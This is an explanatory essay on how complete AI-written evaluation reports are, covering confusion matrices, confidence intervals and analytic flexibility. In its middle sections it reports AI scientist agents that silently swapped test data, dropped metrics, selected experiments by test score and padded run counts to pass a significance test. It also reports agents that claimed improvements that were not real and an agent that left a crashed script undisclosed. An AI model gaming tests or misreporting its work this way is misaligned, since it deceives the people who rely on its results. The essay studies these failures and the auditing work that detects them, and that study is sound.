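# Completeness of AI-written evaluation reports: uncertainty, error structure and confusion matrices

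## What a complete evaluation report tells its reader

An evaluation report states how an AI system did on a set of test items and what follows from the result. The items may be exam questions, programming tasks, requests that a chatbot ought to refuse, or longer jobs for an agent, a language model that uses tools such as a browser or a database. Companies read these reports to compare models or decide whether a new version is fit for release. *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that runs evaluations from a plain-language request, points out that evaluation results increasingly inform decisions about deployment and risk.

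Language models now write some of these reports, and often carry out the analysis behind them. In *LLM Evaluation Agent*, Gomes (2026) describes a tool that lets the user explain in ordinary language what to evaluate. The agent then generates the test data, sets up the graders, runs the evaluation, analyses the results and returns a PDF. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system, EvalAgent, which works in six stages from an evaluation plan to a written report with recommendations. The process is much the same in each case. The system under test responds to every item, and a grader (a program, a person or another language model) scores each response. Software aggregates the scores, and a language model writes the report from the aggregates.

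An evaluation report is complete if a reader who has only the prose can work out how far to trust the score, which errors the system made, and whether another defensible analysis of the same data would have given a different answer. A headline score alone doesn't meet this standard.

### Two filters with the same accuracy

Suppose a company tests two filters that should block harmful requests to a chatbot. The test set holds 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. A confusion matrix is a table that counts items by their true class and by the class the system gave them. Here are the matrices for both filters, side by side:

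| True class | A blocks | A lets through | B blocks | B lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (50) | 20 | 30 | 45 | 5 |
| Harmless (950) | 10 | 940 | 35 | 915 |

If "harmful" is the positive class, harmful requests that a filter blocks are true positives and those it lets through are false negatives. Harmless requests that it blocks are false positives, and those it lets through are true negatives. Accuracy is the share of all requests that the filter classifies correctly. Filter A gets 20 + 940 right and Filter B gets 45 + 915 right, so both are 96.0% accurate on the 1,000 requests. A misses 30 harmful requests and B misses 5, but someone who reads only the accuracy has no reason to prefer either filter. A filter that blocked nothing would be 95.0% accurate, because 950 of the requests are harmless.

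Three ratios from the same table show how the two filters differ. Recall is the share of all harmful requests that the filter blocks, which is 40.0% for A (20 of 50) and 90.0% for B (45 of 50). Specificity is the share of harmless requests that the filter lets through, 98.9% for A and 96.3% for B. Precision is the share of blocked requests that were harmful, 66.7% for A (20 of 30) and 56.3% for B (45 of 80). Doctors judge diagnostic tests by the same quantities, though they usually call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* introduces them as ways to compare a cheaper or gentler test with a "gold standard", the benchmark test for the disease. The reference in an AI evaluation is the "true class" in the table, which is the label that the test's makers or their grader attached to each request, and those labels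 can be wrong.

*Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* notes that which class counts as positive is a matter of convention, but the choice changes what a figure such as recall means. If the company had called "harmless" the positive class, Filter A's recall would be 98.9% and its precision 96.9%, even though the filter's decisions would be the same. A report that gives a recall of 98.9% without naming the positive class could be describing a filter that misses three in five harmful requests.

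If the company moves from A to B, it catches 25 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 25 more harmless ones. Accuracy stays the same because it counts both errors equally, which is an implicit judgement that they are equally bad. If a missed request could help someone build a weapon and a wrong block delays a user by half a minute, B is far better. If the harmful requests are mostly mild rudeness and the filter sits in front of a tool for hospital staff, A may be the better choice. The reader needs the four counts to choose between them.

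The matrix shows only part of the error structure, meaning how errors are distributed by type, severity, subgroup and run, and whether they occur together. Filter A's 30 misses could be scattered, or they could all be requests in one language. The two matrices also don't show whether the filters fail on the same requests. If the company ran both and blocked whatever either one flagged, it would miss between 0 and 5 harmful requests and wrongly block between 35 and 45 harmless ones. The company would have to compare the results item by item to narrow those ranges.

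### How sure the score is

A score comes from one set of questions, and a different set would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats an evaluation as an experiment whose questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The test score estimates the average score over the whole pool. The standard error is the standard deviation of this estimate over repeated samples. A confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true average at a stated rate, usually 95%.

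For each filter, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 95% to 97%. The intervals are identical because they depend only on the accuracy and the number of requests, which are the same for both filters. Adding an interval to the company's accuracy-only summary would therefore not help a reader tell the filters apart. Uncertainty and error structure are separate gaps, and filling one does not fill the other. The interval for recall would be much wider than the one for accuracy, because recall is calculated from only the 50 harmful requests rather than all 1,000 requests.

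Miller uses a made-up example to show what a reader loses when a report omits confidence intervals. A team compares two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks. Dreadnought leads on two of them by about three percentage points each, and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the third, a mathematics test. The 95% intervals for Dreadnought's two leads both include zero, while the interval for Galleon's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. Galleon's lead is therefore the only statistically significant difference, even though Dreadnought scored higher on more benchmarks. Miller also noted that error bars were "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer evaluations, so AI writers didn't start the habit of omitting them.

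Noise comes from the model's answers as well as from the choice of questions, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. A reader therefore needs to know both how many questions there were and how many times the system answered each one.

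Readers may misunderstand a reported interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found widespread misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training. A common one is to take a 95% interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true value. The 95% is instead the share of intervals that would contain the true value if the procedure were repeated many times. This seems to me a reason to add a sentence of explanation next to the interval rather than to drop it.

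### What another analysis would have shown

An evaluation's score depends on how the analyst chooses to count the raw responses. Suppose that for 20 of the 30 harmful requests Filter A missed, it returned nothing before the time limit. Counting these as misses gives 96.0% accuracy and 40.0% recall, while dropping them as technical failures gives 98.0% accuracy and 66.7% recall. Both choices are defensible, since the first reflects what happens to users and the second reflects how the filter performs when it returns a result. Researchers call this freedom analytic flexibility, and a reader who sees only one result can't know about the other.

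AI systems that run evaluations make such choices on their own. In a run that Shen and colleagues describe, their system found that TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common falsehoods, had no test portion, so it used the validation portion instead. The system saves such decisions and its reasons for them in the run record (the stored outputs, logs, code and settings of the evaluation), but the finished report may not include them.

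### How an AI-written report comes about

AgentX, which sells software for testing and monitoring agents, documents its process in enough detail to follow the information from one step to the next. According to AgentX's *Offline Evaluation*, the customer first builds a dataset of test questions with optional expected answers. The software then calls the agent once per test case and scores each response immediately. The main grader is a language model, the "judge", which gives a rating from 0 to 10 and a written justification. When the customer closes the run, the average, minimum, maximum and number of rated responses become available. According to AgentX's *Quick Start*, these figures come directly from the individual scores, and the written report is a separate, optional step.

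AgentX's *AI Analysis Report* describes a pipeline in which one to three judge models score every response. The software condenses their output into summaries of questions, then of question clusters, and finally into one qualitative report.

Some detail is lost when the judge reduces a long response to a number and a short justification, and more is lost when the software averages the scores. An average rating of 8 could mean that every response earned an 8, or that four in five earned a 10 and the rest a 0. The minimum and maximum help distinguish these cases, but they don't show how many responses scored near the bottom, and they aren't enough to calculate a standard error. For pass-or-fail results, the pass rate and the number of items are enough for a simple one, but for ratings from 0 to 10 the calculation requires the spread of the individual scores, which can't be recovered from the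 average.

The largest loss of information happens when the aggregate results are turned into prose. The report that AgentX documents has fields for a narrative summary, strengths, weaknesses, recommendations and an overall rating of "high", "medium" or "low", along with assessments of the agent's reasoning, tool use and instruction-following. It includes a score for instruction-following, and one of the company's AgentX code examples also prints a measure of how similar the responses were to the expected answers. None of the listed fields is for a confidence interval, a confusion matrix or even the number of responses rated. The closest thing to a statement of uncertainty is a consistency score from 0 to 10, which describes how much the agent's responses to one question varied between runs but doesn't give a range for the average.

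The summary field is free text, so a model could include an interval, but nothing in the documented design requires one. A report on the two filters could fairly list "rarely blocks harmless requests" as a strength of both and "lets some harmful requests through" as a weakness of both. Readers could not tell from this whether a filter let through 5 out of 50 harmful requests or 30 out of 50.

Other designs compress results in similar ways. The executive summary in Zhou and colleagues' report template gives the number of test cases, the success rate to one decimal place and a status of "Excellent", "Good" or "Poor", but has no line for an interval. ServiceNow's *Agentic evaluation run results* also attaches an action to each band. A success rate from 90% to 100% is "Excellent", and the customer should proceed with confidence. A rate from 70% to 89% is "Good", and the customer should be cautious.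 An agent that succeeds on 18 of 20 tasks is rated "Excellent", though a 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 70% to 97% and covers nearly all of the "Good" band.

An automated process can show readers the structure of errors if its designers include it. The reports of Shen and colleagues group failures by cause and link the totals to tables of individual cases. The interface of *Agentic CLEAR* (2026), a tool for diagnosing agents, shows scores for individual items and the distribution of errors next to its list of recurring problems.

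### Never calculated, or calculated and left out

A figure may be missing from a report because nobody calculated it or because the writer left it out. For example, AgentX's software has the count of rated responses before the report exists, but the report has no field for it. The company's AgentX dashboard likewise shows, separately from the report, how often the judges' verdicts agreed with user votes and later human scores. Adding a figure that already exists takes one more line of text, and readers with access to the run record can look it up.

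When a report lacks a confidence interval, it is more often because nobody calculated one. Fixing this can take little work. The *evalci* library uses the table of item-level results that evaluation software already produces, and AgentX lets customers download the scored rows without running the analysis. As long as the rows exist, someone can calculate the interval months later.

Sometimes the rows lack the data a calculation needs. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models and agents, includes a constructed example of an agent report that kept the names of the tools the agent used but not the arguments it passed to them. Two of the toolkit's measures of tool use couldn't run on the first case because it also lacked a reference sequence of steps and a list of permitted tools. Similarly, nobody can build a confusion matrix from a dataset without true labels, or measure how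 much a system's answers vary if it answered each question only once. Rewriting the report can't supply the missing data, so whoever plans the evaluation has to decide what to store before the first item runs.

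## What AI-written reports leave out, and how people compare

None of the studies discussed below directly measured how often AI-written reports omit uncertainty and error structure, which would mean counting the confidence intervals and confusion matrices in a few hundred reports. They measured related things, such as whether an AI system disclosed that it had changed the test data, which metrics it reported, and which parts of a template it left empty. Some of the evidence comes from clinical data or general statistics rather than from evaluations of AI systems.

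### Undisclosed changes to data and metrics

The evidence closest to model evaluation comes from "AI scientist" systems, which take a research question, run experiments and write a paper about the results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source examples, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems trained classifiers and wrote papers on how well the classifiers did on a test set, so the papers were effectively evaluation reports.

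The researchers invented a task that could not have appeared in the underlying language models' training data. Each item was a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether its correct label was "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. In one experiment the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%, because every flipped label would count as an error. A score well above that ceiling would suggest that the system had trained on the test data.

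Neither system did so in its 20 runs, yet The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy three times and 97.5% once. The researchers traced these scores to the code, where the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or a dataset it had generated. It made such changes in five runs, and Agent Laboratory made them in two. Agent Laboratory did not mention the change in either paper, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left it out too. Across both systems, seven of 40 runs (17.5%) used altered data, with a 95% interval from roughly 9% to 32%.

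An undisclosed subsample also misleads a reader who calculates the missing confidence interval. The full test set had 10,000 items, so an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. If the system had used only 500 of those items, the standard error would be about 2 points. A reader who trusted the stated size of the test set would calculate an interval less than a quarter as wide as it should be.

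In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid accuracy metrics. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many different colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one metric would come out lower. A system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher one.

The two systems reported both of the user's metrics in only 39 of 80 runs. Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of its 40 runs and only the shape-weighted one in the other 23. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of its 40 runs, only the shape-weighted one in 2, and neither in 16. In those 16 it used substitutes such as the F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall), the training loss, or a measure of its own.

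The omissions seem arbitrary rather than strategic. When the prompt listed the shape-weighted metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which corrupted labels made the other metric look better. Luo and colleagues therefore found no evidence of deliberate misuse. Readers lose the same information either way, but arbitrary omissions shouldn't consistently inflate reported scores, and clearer instructions may be enough to prevent them.

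The choice of test sets was more skewed. The researchers offered 20 datasets in five tiers of difficulty and asked for a selection of four. When they also supplied the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's selections came from the easiest tier. Without those scores, the share was 18.0%. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. If a paper describes only the four chosen datasets, its readers can't tell that sixteen others were available. Although the prompt asked for the datasets to be named, only 350 of The AI Scientist v2's 1,000 research plans named them when the scores were supplied, and 308 of 1,000 did when they weren't.

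### Which experiments reach the report

An AI scientist system usually runs several experiments and writes up one. Machine learning researchers are supposed to make that choice using training and validation data, and to use the test data only once, at the end. In both systems, the internal reward function, which scores candidate experiments, has access to the test results before the choice is made.

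To find out whether test scores influenced selection, Luo and colleagues collected sets of five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance, and recorded which candidate the reward function picked. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate by training and validation now had the worst test score. Agent Laboratory had picked that candidate in 78.5% of 200 trials, and after the reversal it did so in 43.5%. In The AI Scientist v2, the rate fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, and the candidate with the worst training and validation results, which the system had never picked before, was picked 49.0% of the time.

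Picking the classifier with the best test score inflates the reported accuracy, even if every candidate is equally good. Suppose five classifiers each have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on a different set of 1,000 items. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the best of the five will be about 1.5 points above 80% on average. The gain is smaller if all five are tested on the same items, because their scores then tend to be correlated. A confidence interval around the winner's score wouldn't correct for this, because it would be centred on the inflated score, so the reader also needs to know how many candidates there were.

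Prime Intellect, an AI company, had a related problem when it ran agents on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. The company says models in earlier runs "would abuse the number of samples to pass the statistical test". One way to do this is to keep adding training runs until the average happens to pass. Checking a 5% significance test five times as the data accumulate raises the chance of a false pass to about 14%. A report that gives only the final average and number of runs doesn't show whether the agent fixed that number beforehand.

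Prime Intellect responded by changing the rules so that an agent must now complete eight runs with an average loss (prediction error) below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the contest's target of 3.28. The company estimates the chance of passing by luck at about one in a thousand. It also had a separate language model audit every run hourly, and hundreds of these audits found no cheating.

Agents can also misread their own results before any report exists. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scored the logs of 119 existing agent runs, including eight on the speedrun and others on Chip-Bench, where agents improve a hardware design. For each experiment with a logged result, the study compared the agent's verdict with whether the result had truly beaten the best one so far in that run. These are the shares that had:

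| The agent's verdict | Speedrun | Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict stated | 3% | 31% |

On the speedrun, agents' claims of improvement were usually wrong but still somewhat informative, because the other results were almost never improvements. On Chip-Bench, the claims gave almost no information, because results that agents called improvements were real improvements about as often as results they did not comment on. Agents still built later experiments on 91% of the claimed improvements on the speedrun and 52% of those on Chip-Bench.

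Random variation between runs probably explains some of this, and an interval around each result would have shown the agent that variation. Chip-Bench hides its grader, so an agent may also have been judging by a different measurement. An agent that wrote "improvement" may have been comparing with its previous attempt rather than its best. These were working notes on engineering experiments, not evaluation reports, but a language model that writes a report from such notes starts with their mistaken verdicts.

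### Whether a reader could notice

Luo and colleagues tested whether an outside auditor could detect four faults: a poor choice of benchmarks, training on test data, misuse of metrics, and selection by test score. The auditor was itself a language model. For each fault it judged 200 cases, half of them faulty, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code together. The published rates work out to the following counts over all 800 cases:

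| What the auditor had | Faulty cases flagged (of 400) | Sound cases flagged (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 188 | 177 |
| Paper, logs and code | 313 | 120 |

With only the paper, the auditor did barely better than chance, partly because of the study's design. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so the researchers planted them by hand. To plant training on test data, they edited the code and logs, which may have left no sign of the fault in the paper. The comparison is more informative for selection by test score, which the systems did on their own. The auditor caught 32% of those cases from the papers alone and 67% with logs and code.

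Even the better-informed auditor would be awkward to use where faults are uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 reports were faulty, it would flag about 78 of the faulty ones and 270 of the sound ones, so fewer than one in four flags would be correct.

### Negative results and too many caveats

Luo and colleagues studied systems from 2025. A more recent paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found that agents behaved more scrupulously than those systems. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike those it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The researchers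 who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

This is AI research rather than routine evaluation, but in both there is the same incentive to omit inconvenient results. The agents mostly didn't omit them. They started with claims that would have made a paper more appealing and dropped them when the experiments contradicted them. In the persona run, the agent dropped its planned main finding after an early test showed no effect, and later ran a comparison that overturned the replacement claim. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents also supplied a script that reproduced every result.

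I count this as real evidence against the idea that AI systems make their reports sound more positive than the results justify. But it comes from very few runs, and the agents knew reviewers would grade them against the NeurIPS criteria, which may have made them more careful than they would be with an internal report that nobody checks.

The agents did much worse on statistical uncertainty. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents presented underpowered negative results as substantive findings. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If an agent tries two methods on 50 items each, and their true success rates are 50% and 60%, a standard test would detect the difference only about one time in six. The 95% interval for the difference would extend about 19 points either side of the estimate. Most such experiments would therefore find no significant difference,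 but that wouldn't show that the methods perform equally well. Readers need the interval to see how large a difference the results leave open.

In the paper on tabular data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so lack of money wasn't the reason the experiments were small.

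The agents' papers contained many caveats. The other grader, David Africa, described the persona paper as "dense and heavily hedged", which made it hard for him to work out what the agent had done. The caveats accumulated partly because the drafts went through repeated rounds of AI review. When a review criticized an experiment's design, the agents tended to narrow the claim and add a qualification instead of running a better experiment. A study that counted hedging words would have rated these papers highly for expressing uncertainty. A repeat of one of the experiments with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all of the same failings.

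### Checks that nobody asked for

Instructions strongly affect what an agent leaves out. The clearest demonstration comes from clinical data analysis, not model evaluation. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the public data from an earlier study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration. The researchers had the original analysis script, so they could compare the agent's work with a known answer.

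The researchers used three levels of prompt. The first asked the agent to propose research questions. The second gave it a broad aim and asked it to write and carry out a statistical analysis plan. The third supplied a plan and asked only for the analysis. They ran each prompt three times in each of three versions of Claude: Chat, Code and Cowork, which has the most autonomy. Of the 27 runs, 18 included an analysis and 17 produced a complete one.

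All nine plans the agent wrote named the right statistical methods and the main groups of variables, but their details were less complete. The three Code plans were nearly identical, and all were vague about the scale for measuring eyesight and how to treat the number of injections a patient had received. The two best plans still led to some of the worst results, because the agent's code departed from them.

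The agent's plainest omission was not checking whether its main method suited the data. That method was a Cox model, which compares how soon an event happens in different groups and assumes that the ratio between the groups' rates stays constant over time. Several key variables in this dataset broke that assumption. The agent never tested the assumption in the 18 original analysis runs and mentioned it in only one. When the researchers later asked explicitly for diagnostic checks, the agent did them in 17 of 18 runs, so it had evidently been able to do them from the start.

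Other gaps were harder to see. In one run, the first script crashed, and the agent summarised a corrected version without disclosing the change. In all six Chat and Code runs where the agent wrote its own plan, it analysed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome, compared with 5,978 in the original study, because it excluded a boundary value that the original analysis included. The agent made the same mistake in every repeat, so reporting the spread across runs would have shown no variation in the count and would not have revealed the error.

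The agent then turned its results into narrative summaries. A clinician rated 8 of the 17 as satisfactory on every criterion, found one minor issue in each of another 7, and found serious problems in 2. Most of the summaries kept the qualification that an observational study like this one can show an association between a treatment and an outcome, but not that one caused the other. Four stated this outright. One of the two worst summaries concluded that a drug was superior on an outcome where the original study had found no difference. The other gave a confident explanation for a reversed result that came from faulty code. In nearly all runs, the figures in the plain results text matched the execution logs, so most of the problems came from the analysis and interpretation rather than from copying.

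### Scoring a report as a whole

A model might also leave out an interval because it can't calculate or interpret one correctly. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *StatABench*, tested language models on 404 questions in 18 topics of general statistics, again outside the field of model evaluation. GPT-5.1 correctly answered six of the 11 questions about confidence intervals, DeepSeek-V3 seven and Claude Sonnet 4.5 five. Those scores are unimpressive, but they are also imprecise because there were so few questions. The 95% interval for six out of 11 runs from about 28% to 79%. Newer models have also since replaced all three.

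The benchmark's other half is closer to report writing. Two agent programs, MathModelAgent and LLM-MM-Agent, both running on DeepSeek-V3, wrote full statistical reports on 30 problems adapted from modelling competitions. Gemini 3 Pro scored the reports from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, and human raters scored a subset.

MathModelAgent's reports averaged 71.5 for structure and completeness, and LLM-MM-Agent's averaged 34.0. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap largely to MathModelAgent's fixed template, which ensures that the required sections are present. Both programs used the same language model, so the surrounding software clearly had a large effect on how complete the reports were. AgentX's report format has no field for an interval, and this result suggests that adding one would help. The template seems to have made MathModelAgent's reports less innovative (they scored 14.5 for innovativeness,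 against 65.5 for LLM-MM-Agent's), but that would rarely matter in an evaluation report.

None of the seven criteria directly covers whether the report states its uncertainty. The closest is whether the report identifies and deals with possible bias in the data or the model, and the two programs scored 77.0 and 54.0 on that.

The scores are only as reliable as the judge that assigns them. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Gemini 3 Pro was selected as the judge after averaging a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Grok-4. On "practical science", however, the kappa for MathModelAgent's reports was only 0.092, even though the judge's average score of 91.0 was close to the human average of 87.2.

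Part of that contradiction comes from the method. Zhu and colleagues sorted the scores into 12 bins and treated any two different bins as a disagreement, so a rater who gave 91 and a rater who gave 92 would have disagreed completely. When nearly all the scores are high, chance agreement is also high, which tends to lower kappa. The statistic also pools the judge with the human raters, so some of the disagreement may be among the humans. This kappa stayed low, between 0.010 and 0.180, when the number of bins changed. Asking a judge narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report gives an interval for its main score, would be a better way to measure omissions.

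### Model cards by people and by a language model

The most useful comparison between human and AI writers concerns model cards, documents that describe a machine-learning model, its intended uses and its test results. A model card covers more than an evaluation report does, but it usually contains one. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, took 48 human-written cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They removed these cards from the models' repositories and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from the remaining files and any associated paper. Both sets followed the same template, so the researchers could count which subsections were empty. These are the ones that bear on evaluation:

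| Subsection of the card | Empty in human cards (of 48) | Empty in generated cards (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Variation approaches (how the metrics' variability was estimated) | 34 | 23 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 |
| Performance measures | 7 | 15 |
| Evaluation datasets | 11 | 17 |
| Unitary results (by single factors, such as language) | 14 | 20 |
| Intersectional results (by combinations of factors) | 44 | 41 |
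| Caveats | 3 | 12 |

A standard deviation or confidence interval would belong in the subsection on variation, which people left empty in 71% of their cards and the language model in 48% of its cards. If the two sets of cards were independent samples, the 95% interval for that 23-point difference would run from about 4 to 42 points. However, both sets describe the same 48 models, so a proper calculation would compare the cards pair by pair. The generated cards more often lacked more basic material, namely the performance measures, the evaluation datasets and the caveats.

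Toma and colleagues regenerated the cards for the 26 models that had a paper, this time without giving the language model the paper. The subsection on variation was then empty in 25 of the 26 cards, and the one for intersectional results was empty in all 26. Most of what the generated cards contained about variability therefore seems to have come from papers, where the models' developers had already described it. The language model put this information where more readers would find it, which is useful, but it didn't do the statistics. A filled subsection may also contain no interval, only a sentence about how many times the developers ran a test.

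Toma and colleagues chose long human-written cards for popular models, so typical human cards are probably emptier. To fit the cards into the template, they had a language model rearrange the text, then corrected the result by hand. Anything the model had dropped went into a section for additional information, so some human cards with an empty subsection on variation may have had the relevant sentence elsewhere.

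The generated cards had another advantage because the prompt told the language model to write "Insufficient information" wherever the files didn't support an answer. Most human writers just leave out the topic of variation approaches, but a reader who sees "Insufficient information" under that heading knows something is missing and can ask for it.

### Do AI systems omit more than people?

People omit a great deal. Miller remarked in 2024 on the absence of error bars in ordinary evaluations, and 34 of the 48 human-written model cards had nothing under variation. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark tests models on confidence intervals, but their paper gives none for each model's accuracy by topic, even for a topic with 11 questions. In the eye study, the published human analysis used a Cox model whose assumption several variables violated. Its script also didn't account for the possibility that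 two eyes can belong to the same patient, an omission that usually makes standard errors too small. Claude's analyses had the same two gaps.

None of these studies can show who omits more, because none gave people and AI systems the same run records and asked both for a report. The people who wrote the model cards may have known things about their models that weren't in the repository files. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the people and the agents worked on the same questions but ran different experiments. The agent's persona paper had no figures in its main text and 16 references, while the original had 15 figures and 52 references, but this reflects differences in the research as much as in the reporting. The eye study used the same data for both, but it treated the human analysis as the answer key, so on most measures the people could not have scored worse than the agent.

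A fair test would start with a set of finished evaluations whose run records contain everything a complete report needs, including item-level results, true labels, repeated runs and a log of excluded items. The organisers would give each record to a person who writes such reports for a living and to an AI system, with the same instructions and template. Raters who weren't told who wrote each report would then check it against a fixed list: the number of items, an interval for the main score, the four counts of the confusion matrix, the items excluded, and the number of runs the author chose from. Because the records would contain all of this or the data to calculate it, the writer would be responsible for anything missing from the report.

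The test should vary the instructions. The eye study suggests that the same model would produce very different reports depending on whether the request listed the required statistics, and the same may be true of people. The test would also have to be fairly large. If people left out the interval in 70% of reports and AI systems in 50%, the organisers would need roughly 90 reports from each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer would be enough if people and AI systems tended to leave it out for the same records, because the analysis could then compare the two reports on each record.

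## How far results move when AI systems choose the analysis

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Since every team had the same data, the disagreement came from choices such as which type of regression to fit, which other variables to control for, and how to treat repeated observations of one player. Counting significant results can overstate such a disagreement, because two teams with almost the same estimate may fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. But later studies found wide differences in the estimates too. When Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, the estimates ranged from strongly negative to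 strongly positive.

Filter A's accuracy moved from 96.0% to 98.0% depending on how the analyst counted timeouts. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this analytic flexibility. In a study of 164 finance teams, Menkveld and colleagues found that results varied between teams about as much as the standard error within one team's analysis. If the two sources of variation are independent, equally large and centred on the true value, a 95% interval that allows only for sampling error would contain the true value about 83% of the time.

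Experiments like this are slow to run with human analysts. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, estimate that the finance study took roughly 27 person-years of labour. Their own version with 150 AI agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. Several groups have now run such experiments with AI analysts, mostly on data from social science, finance or health.

### Repeating the same request

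Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested how much an analysis varies when the request stays the same. They gave six models twelve yearly files of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to write code that combined the files, identified reappointed people, calculated reappointment rates by department and year, and tested whether the rate was related to the number of appointments. The instructions were about as detailed as those a manager might give a junior analyst. The study had 480 runs, ten for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words).

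The estimated relationship varied in size and direction, even between runs with identical settings. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model pick the most likely word every time, did not remove the variation. The conclusions varied less than the estimates. Most runs found no significant relationship, as did the human analyst whose work served as the comparison. Only a few runs, all from the prompt that asked for the whole analysis at once, could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion.

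The estimates differed mainly because the models prepared the data differently, rather than because of the regression itself. The models varied in how they read the years, which of two tied records they put first, and whether they kept records with no department name. These choices determined which rows entered the regression, so the estimates fell into distinct clusters. A report that gave only the regression's name and interval would omit these choices.

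The models in this experiment wrote their code in one go, without seeing any results. An agent that can inspect its output might notice a badly parsed year, but it can also change its method after seeing an answer it doesn't expect. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho, 2026) ran 41 data-science questions 100 times each and found that GPT-4o's results on some of the harder questions split almost evenly between full marks and failure. GPT-4o is an old model and many of those failures were plain mistakes, so the study is weak evidence of how often current systems make different but defensible choices.

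### Which choices move the answer

Gao and Xiao gave their agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, 100 of them on the Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed and reported a trend in percent per year. For each hypothesis, Gao and Xiao measured the range covered by the middle half of the estimates, then measured it again among agents that had made the same key choice. Four of the six were as follows:

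| What the agents measured | Key choice | Range, all agents | Range, same key choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars or shares | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 |
| Volatility | Logarithms or raw values | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | Logarithms or raw values | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 |
| Market efficiency | Type of measure | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 |

Whether agents measured trading volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation between their results. Those that counted dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6%. The fund's share price rose over the period, so the dollar value traded could grow even as the number of shares traded fell. A reader could reconcile the two results if the report stated the unit. Disagreement about market efficiency was harder to explain, because agents that used the same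 type of measure still disagreed about as much as agents overall.

Agents running the same model usually chose the same measures. On market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one family of measures and every Opus agent chose another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents running in OpenAI's Codex, 34 counted volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The range for volume was therefore 1.7 points among the Codex agents and 10.7 among the Claude agents. Someone who checked a result by rerunning Codex would have found agreement without learning that another reasonable measure gave a trend in the opposite direction.

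Human analysts also used methods that no agent tried. All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human teams had calculated relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the wording of their instructions may have favoured a trend line.

They then tested whether discussion would bring the agents' results closer together. First, each agent received written reviews from other AI systems and revised its work. Although 42% of the agents changed their measure, the spread of results stayed almost the same. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of estimates moved towards the middle and 36% moved away from it.

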